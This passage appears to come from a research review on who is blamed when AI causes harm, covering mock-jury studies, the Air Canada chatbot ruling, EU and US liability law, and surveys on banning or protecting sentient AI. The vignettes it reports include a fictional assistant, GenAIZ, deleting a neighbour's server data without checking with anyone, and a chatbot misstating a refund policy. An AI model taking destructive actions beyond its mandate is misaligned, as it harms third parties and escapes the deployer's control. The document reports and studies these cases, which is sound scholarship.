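| Case | What happened | Answers giving the AI some fault |
|---|---|---|
| Fake kidnapping | A fan clones an influencer's voice with GenAIZ and other tools and shares the recordings. A scammer plays one of them to her husband. | 15.6% |
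| Weight-loss plan | A man with a kidney condition ignores GenAIZ's warning to see a doctor, follows its diet and also fasts, as a friend suggested. The fasting damages his kidneys. | 9.5% |
| Leaked manuscript | An editor uploads an author's unpublished novel to GenAIZ, which later reproduces long excerpts for strangers. | 39.6% |
| Data loss | A restaurant owner asks GenAIZ to fix a slow website. It deletes a neighbour's business data from their shared server. | 37.1% |

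Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks on both cases, 69 (36%) assigned the AI some fault in at least one case. When each case is counted separately, 97 of 389 answers (25%) assigned it some fault. Participants mostly assigned the AI fault where it had contributed to the harm. But about one answer in ten gave it some fault for the kidney damage, although the victim's doctor had testified that GenAIZ's diet was safe.

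One juror gave GenAIZ 65% of the fault for the lost data because it had deleted files without checking with anyone. The same juror put no separate blame on Z Inc., reasoning that the company was not directly involved in the deletion. This is close to what Joo calls moral scapegoating. Another juror gave GenAIZ 35% but reasoned that it could delete files only if its deployer's settings allowed this.

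### Two ways to measure leakage

In the second phase, participants learned that the AI was not a legal person and could bear no fault. They then divided 100% among the victim, the deployer and the user. Nobody told them where the AI's share should go, and they could see their earlier answers.

Let V, D and U be the percentages a juror first gave the victim, deployer and user, and let a be the AI's percentage. V′, D′ and U′ are the percentages in the second phase. If the company should answer for everything its AI does, the deployer's share should rise by exactly a and the other shares should stay the same. Any departure from that is absolute leakage:

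absolute leakage = (V′ − V) + (U′ − U) = a − (D′ − D)

A juror might instead keep the remaining parties in the same proportions as before, which means multiplying each share by 100/(100 − a). Proportional leakage is what the victim and user receive beyond that:

proportional leakage = [V′ − 100V/(100 − a)] + [U′ − 100U/(100 − a)] = 100D/(100 − a) − D′

Three participants, whom Nguyen and colleagues identify by number, initially divided fault for the leaked manuscript the same way: 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Redistributing the AI's share proportionally, which means multiplying the other shares by 100/85, gives 11.8% for the victim, 47.1% for the deployer and 41.2% for the user.

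| Juror | Victim | Deployer | User | Absolute leakage | Proportional leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P167 | 10% | 55% | 35% | 0 | −7.9 |
| P099 | 12% | 47% | 41% | 8 | 0.1 |
| P033 | 25% | 30% | 45% | 25 | 17.1 |

P167 moved the AI's whole share to the deployer. P099 wanted the people and the company to share it, and divided it among them almost exactly in proportion. P033 raised the victim's share by 15 points and the user's by 10, and lowered the deployer's by 10, so the deployer had less fault than when some could be assigned to the AI.

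The two measures differ by 7.9 points for all three jurors. The difference is a × (V + U)/(100 − a), or 15 × 45/85, so it depends only on the first answers. A juror who only rescales the shares will therefore show absolute leakage whenever they first assigned some fault to the victim or the user.

That explains much of the gap between the two main results. To allow for rounding, Nguyen and colleagues counted a rise as leakage only if it exceeded one point or a tenth of the AI's original share, whichever was larger. Absolute leakage occurred in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%). The extra blame went to the user alone in 31, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17. Proportional leakage occurred in 26 of 95 answers (27%), with the extra blame going to the user alone in 13, to the victim alone in 10 and to both in 3. The second count leaves out two answers that had given the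 AI 100% of the blame, because they left no blame to divide among the others and so no proportions to preserve.

The 73% is more a legal than a psychological measure of how far jurors fall short of holding a company responsible for its AI as an employer is for an employee. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues cite, a jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer, and the court added the two together. Few of the mock jurors added the AI's share to Z Inc.'s without being asked.

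The 27% is more informative about whether the AI's presence shields the company in particular. It uses the same benchmark as the proportional changes calculated from Joo's fixed-sum results, and courts commonly reassign the share of a defendant who cannot pay in the same way. By that standard, most jurors who had blamed the AI did not favour the company when the AI dropped out, but a sizeable minority did.

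Neither percentage gives the average size of the shift. Some jurors, like P167, gave the deployer more than a proportional share and are left out of a count of leaking answers. No comparison group divided the fault a second time with the AI still on the list, so some of the changes may reflect second thoughts about the case. The jurors also answered individually online, without deliberating in a group of twelve.

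### What leakage can cost a victim

State rules determine how much money depends on the division of fault. Under comparative negligence, a court reduces the award by the victim's percentage of fault. Under proportionate liability, each defendant pays only its own percentage. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full amount the defendants owe from either of them. Some states apply this last rule only to a defendant with more than half of the fault.

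If the user in the manuscript case had no money, the author could collect only from Z Inc. The three jurors' answers would then produce these awards, after the author's own share is deducted.

| Rule for the deployer | P167 | P099 | P033 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportionate liability | $55,000 | $47,000 | $30,000 |
| Joint and several liability from 51% fault | $90,000 | $47,000 | $30,000 |
| Joint and several liability at any fault | $90,000 | $88,000 | $75,000 |

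P099 moved the AI's share in proportion. Under the 51% rule, this leaves the author with $43,000 less than P167's answer does, even though it seems even-handed. A few states are harsher and apply contributory negligence, under which a victim with any fault recovers nothing. In those states, moving a single point of the AI's blame to an otherwise blameless victim could end the victim's claim.

In a third phase, participants learned some of these rules and saw a live calculation of what each defendant would owe. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether they would adjust the fault they assigned to get the victim more money. Few did. Among participants who learned a rule with a threshold, 10 of 258 answers (3.9%) crossed it, compared with 3 of 131 (2.3%) among those who learned only rules without one. Across all the rules, learning about a threshold raised the proportion of answers on the victim's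 side of it by 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6).

Those who did cross the threshold tended to give a new reason instead of mentioning the money. One raised the deployer's fault from 10% to 51%, the exact threshold, assuming that Z Inc. had assured the user that the manuscript would be safe, although the case description contained no such assurance. The analysis covered only threshold crossings, so it could have missed smaller corrections in the victim's favour.

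Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability whenever a careless deployer and a careless user of generative AI together cause harm. As the last row of the table shows, the deployer would then have to pay for the blame shifted to a user who cannot pay. The rule would not help with blame shifted to the victim, or when jurors find the deployer entirely free of fault, as the juror who gave GenAIZ 65% might have done.

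### Whether jurors who see a mind in AI blame it more

At the end of the study, participants rated the AI systems they use in daily life on agency (planning and self-control) and experience (pain and pleasure). If perceived mind leads people to blame an AI, those who rated these systems higher should have given GenAIZ more fault in the first phase. The correlation with fault was 0.12 for agency (interval −0.02 to 0.25) and 0.11 for experience (−0.04 to 0.26). Both intervals include zero and exclude correlations of 0.30 or more.

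Joo found stronger correlations, but Joo's participants rated the AI in the story they were judging. Someone may see no agency in the chatbot that drafts their emails but a lot in a system that decides by itself to delete a server's files. The mock jurors also gave their ratings last, after the experimenters had told them that the law does not treat an AI as a person, which may have lowered the ratings.

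The agency score was also unreliable. Its two questions, on planning and self-control, agreed only moderately, with a reliability of 0.60 where 1 would mean no measurement error. Measurement error weakens a correlation roughly as follows:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of agency × reliability of fault)

Even if the fault scores contained no error, a true correlation of about 0.15 would appear as 0.12. Correcting for this would also raise the upper end of the interval from 0.25 to about 0.32. The correction is approximate, but with it a moderate relation between perceived agency and fault remains barely possible.

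The experience score was reliable (0.92), but 66% of participants rated both pain and pleasure at zero. Most participants also assigned the AI no fault in either case. Because so many people were tied at the bottom of both scales, the correlation depends on a small minority.

The legal training may also have weakened the relation. Participants had just learned to assign fault by asking about care, causation and foreseeability, and their answers to such questions predicted the order of the shares well, as the path model would suggest. People who blame an AI in conversation don't apply those tests first, so their impressions of its mind could matter more. The study therefore provides some evidence that a general tendency to see minds in AI has little effect on jurors, but weak evidence about how they respond to a particular AI that seems to act for itself.

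### When the machine hands over control

In Nguyen and colleagues' cases, the people who took on the AI's share of the blame had used the AI or been harmed by it. Blame can also fall on someone who takes over from an AI at the last moment. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian after its software had handed control to the safety driver, and a grand jury later indicted the driver for negligent homicide. In *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, Avery tested how people eligible for US jury service judge such handoffs.

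Avery builds on Madeleine Clare Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone. A human operator may absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. People who monitor a machine tend to be inattentive, out of practice and too trusting of it, so they perform badly when it suddenly returns control to them.

Participants in the first experiment read about 16 accidents in which an AI had told the driver to take over. Some drivers had only moments to react, while others had been driving for half an hour or more. One group rated who was at fault on a scale from 0 (definitely the driver) to 100 (definitely the AI). Two other groups compared the driver with the AI's developers or with the company that created it.

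A second experiment concerned bail. An expert adviser, either an AI or a human, rated a 26-year-old Black defendant as high risk and recommended bail of $40,000, although $5,000 was more typical. The judge followed the recommendation, the defendant could not pay and stayed in jail, and the court eventually dismissed the charges. Auditors later suspected racial bias.

| Who could be at fault | Participants | Mean (0 = driver or judge, 100 = other party) |
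|---|---|---|
| Driver or AI | 30 | 12.53 |
| Driver or the AI's developers | 30 | 12.45 |
| Driver or the company that created the AI | 30 | 15.36 |
| Judge or AI adviser | 65 | 37.58 |
| Judge or human adviser | 65 | 46.78 |

Participants assigned the judge more of the fault when the adviser was an AI than when it was a human. Avery attributes this to moral capacity, the ability to make moral decisions. Participants rated the judge's moral capacity for the task at 63 out of 100, the human adviser's at 50 and the AI's at 18, and they assigned more fault to parties with higher ratings.

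The relation between perceived moral capacity and fault is weak. The article reports a t-statistic of 5.48 and a p-value of 0.02, but these don't match. If 5.48 is an F-statistic, which would fit the p-value, perceived moral capacity explains only about 2% of the variation in fault. The analysis also pools judges, human advisers and AIs, so the relation may arise largely because people both see more moral capacity in humans and fault them more. The analysis therefore doesn't show that the participants who saw the most moral capacity in the AI also blamed it most.

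The driving results fit Avery's explanation poorly. If the AI received little blame because it lacks moral capacity, its developers, who are people, should have received much more, but they received almost exactly as little. Avery suggests that participants may think of the AI, its developers and the company as one unit, or may regard a group of people much as they regard a machine. A simpler possibility is that the driver seemed best placed to prevent the crash because he or she was holding the wheel. McManus and colleagues found that manufacturers received more blame when drivers were less involved, which would also fit an explanation based on control.

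Avery's scale has the same drawback as a fixed-sum question, but it does let respondents blame the company. The result is therefore worrying for anyone who expects jurors to blame the maker rather than the operator.

An explanation helped in the bail case. Avery repeated the AI version with 80 new participants and told half of them about research showing that handoffs put the recipient at a disadvantage. The average was 38.28 without this information and 49.43 with it, so the informed group assigned about equal fault to the judge and the AI. But the explanation said outright that handoffs set people up to fail, and participants may have just followed the hint. A defendant's lawyer would probably object if a judge gave jurors such a one-sided instruction.

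### Air Canada's chatbot

Companies have an obvious reason to encourage the idea that an AI acts for itself. Air Canada came close to doing so in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the airline's chatbot told Moffatt that a traveller could book a flight and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The chatbot linked to Air Canada's bereavement page, which ruled out applications after travel, and the airline refused the refund.

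Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean, in his own words, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the submission remarkable. He rejected the argument because the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website, and the company was responsible for everything on its website.

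The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the other page. In the jury study's terms, that would have shifted blame for the chatbot's error onto the victim. Rivers saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of a company's website against another. The Munich court gave Google a similar answer.

Air Canada had to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages. Rivers found that the airline itself had failed to take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate. Because the company was liable for its own negligence, the tribunal did not have to decide whether a chatbot can be at fault or what kind of mind it has.

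### European product liability rules

A victim who has to prove negligence may struggle to find out what a developer did wrong. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) removes the need to prove negligence for some harms. It counts software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for damage from a defect. The victim must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. If technical complexity makes the defect or the link excessively difficult to prove, a court must presume it once the victim has shown that it is likely.

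The new rules cover products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the previous rules, though Product Law Perspective (2026) notes that a later substantial modification or update can bring them under the new ones. That could matter for AI systems because developers change them often.

Several provisions limit how a manufacturer could blame its AI or someone else. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after release when they judge whether it is defective. A manufacturer normally escapes liability if the defect probably arose after the product went on sale, but not if the defect comes from software that the manufacturer still controls, including updates. A company therefore could not easily argue that its AI had developed the harmful behaviour by itself. It can still defend itself by proving that scientific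 knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

Under the directive, a manufacturer's liability to the victim does not fall because a third party, such as a careless user, contributed to the damage, but it may fall, even to nothing, if the victim was at fault. The victim could therefore lose compensation if the AI's share of blame shifts to them, but not if it shifts to the user.

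These protections cover only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that is not used purely for work, and the loss of data that people do not use for work. They probably would not help any of the victims in Nguyen and colleagues' four cases. Three of those victims lost money or business data, and the fourth had an injury that the AI's diet had not caused. Moffatt's overpriced ticket and PocketOS's deleted database would also fall outside the directive, although national laws on contracts and negligence would still apply.

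Liability also falls mainly on manufacturers and importers. A business that deploys another company's AI counts as a manufacturer if it puts its own name on the system, or substantially modifies it and then supplies it or puts it into service.

### American laws that deny AI personhood

Several US states have instead passed laws on the legal status of AI. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Tennessee followed on 28 April 2026. According to a summary by the bill tracker FastDemocracy, Tennessee's law clarifies that "person" in the state's code does not include artificial intelligence, an algorithm, software, hardware or any type of machine.

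Liability is only one motive for bills that deny AI personhood. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) mentions companies that appointed robots as chief executives and candidates who tried to run AI systems for public office. In Oklahoma, bill sponsor Cody Maynard said AI should have no more rights than a hammer, SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reports. He also wanted to stop companies from shifting responsibility for accidents "onto the AI", according to The Regulatory Review.

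Oklahoma's House passed Maynard's bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026) shows no action after 21 April, when the bill was waiting for a Senate vote. By June the state had passed almost no AI rules, and Maynard was considering new versions of some proposals, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026).

Ohio's proposal goes furthest on both mind and liability. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities" for all purposes of state law and void any attempt to hold one liable. A company could not excuse itself merely by labelling its system "aligned" or "ethically trained". Strohacker's official summary, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025), lists bearing liability, marrying, owning property and leading a business among the things an AI could not do. A House committee held hearings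 in October and November 2025 (Ohio House of Representatives, *House Bill 469*), and the bill was still pending in June 2026.

Under the bill, the owner or user who directed or employed an AI would instead be responsible for harm it caused, even when someone had misused it. Developers and manufacturers would be liable for defects in design, construction or instructions, but not for misuse by others unless there was negligence or a design defect. "Owner" covers anyone who creates, controls, deploys or operates a system, so it might include developers, but the separate rule for developers suggests that the bill's sponsors mainly had others in mind. A law that stops companies from blaming their AI could therefore leave much of the blame with the person who used it.

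A law like Tennessee's does not settle who pays. It gives jurors much the same information that Nguyen and colleagues gave their jurors before the second phase, when most of those who had blamed the AI moved some of its share to the user or the victim. To protect victims from this, legislators would also have to specify who takes the AI's share. Colorado has done part of that in a 2026 law, described by Nguyen and colleagues, on automated systems that influence important decisions about people. In state discrimination cases over such decisions, the law, in force from January 2027, divides responsibility among developers and deployers according to how far each was at fault.

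None of this requires a legislature to decide whether AI can feel. In the Regulatory Review article, Tony Rost criticises these laws for permanently settling an open scientific question and recommends clauses that would force lawmakers to revisit them. Rost accepts the aim of keeping companies liable and argues that the clauses are compatible with it. The Air Canada decision supports that view, since Rivers held the company liable without making any finding about sentience.

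Regulators can also investigate the companies directly. In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

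A subpoena can compel documents and testimony that show what a developer knew before an incident, though it does not establish fault. Carro and Lagnado's participants read how the developer had tested its system, but real jurors can learn this only if someone has obtained the evidence.

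## How perceived feeling affects support for restricting or banning AI

Courts and juries assign responsibility after an AI has caused harm, but governments and companies can act earlier by restricting what AI systems may do or banning some kinds of AI. Seeing feeling in an AI could lead people to care about it and oppose harsh limits on it, or it could alarm them and make them want nobody to build a machine with feelings.

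Whether perceived feeling raises or lowers support may depend on the type of limit. A chatbot already in use that could feel might suffer if its developer cut it off from the people it talks to. A ban on creating AI with feelings harms no existing system, so a person can support one out of concern for AI. In 2021, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a moratorium on creating any AI that might be conscious, in order to avoid artificial suffering (*AI and Consciousness*, 2026).

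People who support a ban on AI that seems to feel may fear it, or they may want to prevent it from suffering. Most of the evidence concerns bans on creating AI. Researchers have rarely asked whether people would restrict a system that seems to feel while keeping it in use.

### An assistant that enjoys a cool breeze

The most detailed experiments, reported in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, used a fictional assistant called Corion. Across four experiments, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues told 2,702 US adults that Corion does calculations, solves problems, and finds and summarises information. They described it as autonomous, sentient, both or neither.

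Each description consisted of seven statements and a short example in which a breeze cools a room. The autonomous Corion turns itself on, decides to stop doing calculations and reads about wind and heat instead. The non-autonomous Corion stays off until someone needs a new calculation. The sentient Corion feels intense pleasure at the breeze and stays content long afterwards, while the non-sentient one feels nothing.

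All participants then read about Corion's day at work. The morning goes well, but in the afternoon the boss tells Corion that it is to blame for a mistake and must work overtime, while its colleagues can stop. This treatment may have made participants sympathetic, especially when Corion could feel, so the results on moral concern may not apply to an AI that nobody has treated badly.

Experiment 1 (254 people) varied only autonomy, and Experiment 2 (256) varied only sentience. Experiments 3 (741) and 4 (1,451) combined the two, so every participant read about both.

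The descriptions strongly affected how people saw Corion. On scales from 0 to 100, ratings of its autonomy in Experiment 1 averaged 75 when the text described it as autonomous and 12 when the text denied this. In Experiment 2, ratings of its sentience averaged 69 when the text said it could feel and 6 when the text said it could not. Telling participants that Corion could feel therefore avoided the floor effect seen with real AI systems, though some participants may only have repeated what they had read.

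Describing an AI as having feelings also made people see it as more autonomous, and vice versa. In Experiment 2, reading about Corion's feelings raised ratings of its autonomy by 37 points, although the text described only its senses and emotions. In Experiment 1, a description of autonomy raised ratings of sentience by 30 points. Both effects were much smaller in Experiments 3 and 4, where the text covered both qualities. People who start to see feeling in a chatbot may therefore also assume that it acts for itself, unless they have information to the contrary.

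Participants answered the remaining questions, which were about AI in general, on a scale from 1 to 7. They rated statements about the moral treatment of AIs (for example, that AIs deserve respect), whether fairness and justice apply to AIs, the harm AI may do, and bans on advanced AI.

The table shows how much each description changed the answers. It uses Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. For Experiments 3 and 4, the paper gives F-statistics, which compare the variation between groups with the variation within them. One can convert them approximately:

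d = 2 × √(F ÷ residual degrees of freedom)

Experiment 3 has 737 residual degrees of freedom and Experiment 4 has 1,447, which is roughly the number of participants in each. "Near 0" means between -0.07 and 0.07, and an asterisk marks results that were not statistically significant.

| Effect (Cohen's d) | Autonomy, Exp. 1 | Sentience, Exp. 2 | Autonomy, Exp. 3 | Sentience, Exp. 3 | Autonomy, Exp. 4 | Sentience, Exp. 4 |
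|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral treatment | 0.44 | 0.24* | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Fairness and justice | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.14* | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Perceived harm from AI | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.24 | near 0* | 0.11 | near 0* |
| Support for bans | 0.12* | 0.30 | near 0* | −0.15 | near 0* | near 0* |

### More concern from sentience, more threat from autonomy

Describing AI as sentient or as autonomous generally raised moral consideration for it. Sentience had the larger effect in Experiments 3 and 4, though only slightly in Experiment 4. Autonomy had the larger effect in Experiments 1 and 2, but these used separate groups of people and the difference could be due to chance.

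The researchers also averaged all 42 effects from the four experiments and found a clearer difference, with averages of 0.90 for sentience and 0.70 for autonomy. These averages include ratings of Corion's mind, which changed far more than attitudes towards AI did. Describing Corion as having feelings will naturally raise mind ratings that cover feelings, so the averages overstate how much more sentience matters for moral concern.

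In Experiment 4, participants showed more concern for AI when Corion was described as autonomous, sentient or both than when it was described as neither. Describing it as both did not produce significantly more concern than describing it as only one. If people protect beings because they think those beings can feel, autonomy without sentience should add little concern. But autonomy still made Corion seem slightly more sentient, which may explain the added concern. Exploratory analyses suggested that this perception contributed to moral concern.

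Perceived threat followed a different pattern. Autonomy made AI seem more threatening every time the researchers varied it. Sentience did so only in Experiment 2, where participants were told nothing about Corion's autonomy and apparently assumed it. When the text specified whether Corion could act for itself, its feelings did not make AI seem more threatening. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues therefore suggest that sentience may alarm people because it makes them think of autonomy.

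### Three different effects on support for bans

Support for bans did not change in step with perceived threat. Autonomy did not significantly change support in any experiment. Sentience raised support by about 0.6 points in Experiment 2 (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 1.1), lowered it slightly in Experiment 3 and made no difference in Experiment 4.

The researchers offer two explanations for the reversal between Experiments 2 and 3. One is that ChatGPT had changed news coverage of AI by the time of Experiment 3. The other is that Experiment 3 labelled autonomy and sentience as separate qualities, which may have seemed wrong to people who think sentience includes autonomy. When Experiment 4 removed the labels, the negative effect disappeared, which fits the second explanation, but the positive effect from Experiment 2 did not return.

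Assumed autonomy doesn't easily explain the increase in support for bans in Experiment 2 either. It could explain why sentience made AI seem more harmful there, but autonomy had no clear effect on support for bans, even in the largest experiment. A simpler possibility is that the estimates in Experiments 2 and 3 were off by chance in opposite directions. The average of the three sentience estimates, weighted by sample size, is practically zero (d between −0.02 and −0.01). Experiment 4's estimate alone is precise enough to make an effect as large as the one in Experiment 2 very unlikely among Experiment 4's participants.

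The results for autonomy are less conclusive than they look. Participants who saw AI as more harmful also tended to support bans, with correlations of 0.45 to 0.58. Suppose that perceived harm does lead people to support bans, and that the correlation measures how strongly. The expected effect of autonomy is then

effect on bans = effect on perceived harm × correlation

For Experiment 4 this gives 0.11 × 0.58, or about 0.06, with a margin of error of about ±0.10, so even an experiment with 1,451 people could easily miss an effect that small. The results rule out a large effect of autonomy on support for bans, but not a small one. An earlier experiment cited in the paper did find that describing robots as autonomous raised support for halting robotics research.

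The questions about bans also had little to do with the story, since they concerned advanced AI in general and did not mention Corion. Only one of the three was about sentient AI, and leaving it out did not change the results. Another proposed a global ban on developing AI-enhanced humans, and reading about an assistant with feelings seems unlikely to change views on that. The researchers acknowledge that beliefs about one AI may have little influence on policy views. They did not ask whether Corion itself should have fewer permissions or more supervision. Sympathy for Corion would be more likely to affect those answers.

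### Public support for banning sentient AI

The Sentience Institute, a US research organisation, has run the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey since 2021. In 2023, 69% of respondents supported a ban on sentient AI, 71% agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect, and 38% supported legal rights for them.

If the same people answered the questions about bans and respect, these figures imply that at least about 40% agreed with both. People could consistently hold both views if they would rather not create a being than risk mistreating it, but the survey does not show that this was their reason.

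Much of the support for banning sentient AI may have little to do with feeling. In 2023, 69% of Americans supported a ban on sentient AI, and 63% supported one on AI smarter than humans. Americans still want more control over AI in general. In a survey of 1,330 US adults in February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that majorities also think AI is advancing too quickly.

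More recent AIMS results come from November and December 2024. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compared 1,099 people from a nationally representative sample with 1,510 from Prolific, the recruitment website that supplied participants for the Corion experiments. In the representative sample, 66% supported a ban on developing sentient AI, compared with 57% in the Prolific sample.

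The same report gives earlier figures of 58% for 2021 and 62% for 2023. The institute has also published a figure of 69% for 2023, probably because it collected data twice that year. Each four-point rise could be due to chance, but the eight-point rise over three years is less likely to be.

Prolific participants were more likely than the representative sample to have talked with an AI (64% against 29%) and less likely to believe that sentient AI already existed (11% against 17%). The representative sample expressed more moral concern for AI and also more support for banning sentient AI. If concern mainly led people to oppose bans, one would expect the more concerned sample to support them less. However, a comparison of two samples can't show whether the individuals who were more concerned were also more likely to support a ban.

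This gap also matters for the Corion experiments. The researchers assigned descriptions at random, so the comparisons between groups are sound for the people who took part. They apply to the wider public only if people who don't use Prolific would react to the descriptions the same way.

Views on bans also depend on whom people trust. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) reports that perceived risk and trust in government, AI companies and AI systems predict support for regulation, ranging from slowing AI development to banning sentient AI. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) reports that people who trust the government tend to favour regulation, while those who trust AI companies tend to oppose it. A scandal at an AI company could therefore increase support for a ban without changing anyone's view of whether AI can feel.

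### What AI researchers and the public would allow

People who build or study AI might judge these questions differently. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. They asked about AI with "subjective experience", which they defined as experiencing the world from a single point of view, including perceiving and feeling. The researchers had published at leading AI venues, but only 6.2% of those who received an invitation took part.

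The table shows the percentages of respondents who agreed and disagreed with some of the statements. The rest were neutral or didn't know. For the last three statements, respondents assumed they were confident that the AI had subjective experience.

| Statement about AI with subjective experience | Public: agree / disagree | AI researchers: agree / disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Governments should ban it | 31% / 41% | 15% / 66% |
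| Developers should never build it | 41% / 31% | 17% / 59% |
| Governments should pass regulation now | 66% / 17% | 41% / 40% |
| Developers should implement safeguards now | 85% / 4% | 68% / 20% |
| It would be more dangerous to humanity than other AI | 59% / 14% | 46% / 25% |
| It should have legal protection from harm and mistreatment | 48% / 28% | 57% / 19% |
| It should be free to act outside others' control | 33% / 51% | 29% / 57% |
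| It should be accountable for its actions | 77% / 10% | 74% / 13% |

The public was more willing than the researchers to prevent such AI from existing. Both groups leaned towards protecting it from mistreatment if it did exist, but most people in both opposed freeing it from human control. Many respondents therefore appear to see protecting an AI that can feel as compatible with restricting it.

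About three-quarters of each group would hold such an AI accountable. This seems to count against typecasting, the theory that people resist seeing a potential victim as a wrongdoer, but the question described no harm and did not compare AI that can feel with AI that can't.

Another question compared AI with and without subjective experience by asking whether society should protect the welfare of various groups for their own sake. Among the public, 22% agreed that it should protect AI without subjective experience, and 43% agreed for AI with it. Among AI researchers, the figures were 12% and 46%. In both groups, 91% agreed for animals. Support for protecting AI was therefore much higher when the AI had subjective experience, but still far lower than support for protecting animals.

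The public's 31% support for a government ban seems to conflict with the AIMS results. Dreksler and colleagues recruited the public through Prolific, so the better comparison is with the 57% in the AIMS Prolific sample. AIMS percentages also leave out people with no opinion. If one leaves out the neutral and "I don't know" answers in the 2024 survey, support for a ban becomes

31.3 ÷ (31.3 + 40.7) = 43%

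That closes nearly half the gap. The wording may explain some of the rest, since people may interpret "sentience" and "subjective experience" differently. The same calculation gives 57% for the statement that developers should never build such AI. Some people may not want governments to forbid AI that feels, even if they object to building it.

Dreksler and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot show whether people want rules to protect humans, AI systems or both. The statement that the public supported most, on safeguards, did not specify whom they would protect. A follow-up survey could ask supporters of a ban whether they would still want one if AI with feelings were certain to be harmless, and then whether they would if it were certain to be happy. People motivated by fear should be more likely to stop supporting a ban in the first case, and people worried about suffering in the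 second.

### The dispute over building AI that seems conscious

These surveys asked people to assume that an AI could feel, but developers have to decide whether to build AI that seems conscious when nobody knows whether it is. In August 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, then chief executive of Microsoft's AI division, published the essay *Seemingly conscious AI is coming*. Dreksler and colleagues quote him calling research on AI welfare "premature, and frankly dangerous".

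People who argue against AI that seems conscious point to the risks of believing that an AI has feelings when it doesn't. Dreksler and colleagues, citing Suleyman among others, mention misplaced attachment to AI systems and mistakes in how society allocates resources, responsibilities and safeguards. For example, a company might hesitate to restrict a faulty companion chatbot because users believe this would hurt the chatbot. If the chatbot feels nothing, the company has left people at risk for no benefit.

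Researchers who take AI welfare seriously worry more about the opposite mistake, dismissing an AI that can suffer. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued in 2024 that a realistic possibility of subjective experience is enough reason to consider an AI's welfare and reduce the risks to it. According to *The Sentience Readiness Index*, Sebo and Long also argue that people should accept a duty of moral consideration towards AI systems by 2030, because the chance that some are conscious is not negligible. They were not replying to Suleyman, but their argument bears on his charge that such research is premature, because waiting for proof that may never come could mean ignoring real suffering indefinitely.

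The two sides disagree partly about how much evidence is enough to act on, and the public sets a high standard. Dreksler and colleagues asked how confident people would need to be that an AI had subjective experience before giving it at least some moral consideration. The median answer was 67% for the public and 65% for AI researchers. The public's median estimate of the probability that any AI had subjective experience was 5% for 2024 and 30% for 2034. The researchers' median estimates were 1% and 25%. Acting as a precaution therefore means acting at a much lower probability than most people say they would accept.

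Concern about AI welfare does not require anyone to build AI that seems conscious. Metzinger's moratorium would cover such systems whenever their makers could not rule out consciousness. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argued for the principle in the title of his 2023 article, *AI systems must not confuse users about their sentience or moral status*. A developer could follow that principle and still fund research on whether its systems can suffer. People disagree more sharply about whether that research is itself harmful, for instance because it encourages people to believe in feelings that don't exist.

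It is uncertain how quickly the public will come to believe that AI has feelings. Caviola (2025), in *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI*, notes that scepticism is high but may weaken as systems become better at human-like interaction. In experiments for *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness*, 3,455 people imagined interacting with future AI systems that looked and behaved just like humans. On average, participants still attributed very little consciousness to these systems. This suggests that human-like behaviour alone may persuade fewer people than critics of such AI fear, although people might respond differently after actually talking to these systems every day for a year.

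Averages also obscure the people most likely to press for change. In the representative 2024 AIMS sample, 17% believed that sentient AI already existed and another 38% weren't sure. *AI rights will divide us* predicts that some people will form strong bonds with human-like AI and demand rights for it, while others will think those rights too costly or risky. According to *AI and Consciousness*, public belief in AI consciousness could pressure developers to protect their systems' welfare even without scientific evidence that the systems are conscious. A committed minority could apply that pressure long before most people think AI has any feelings.

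## How perceived feeling affects willingness to retrain, switch off or delete an AI

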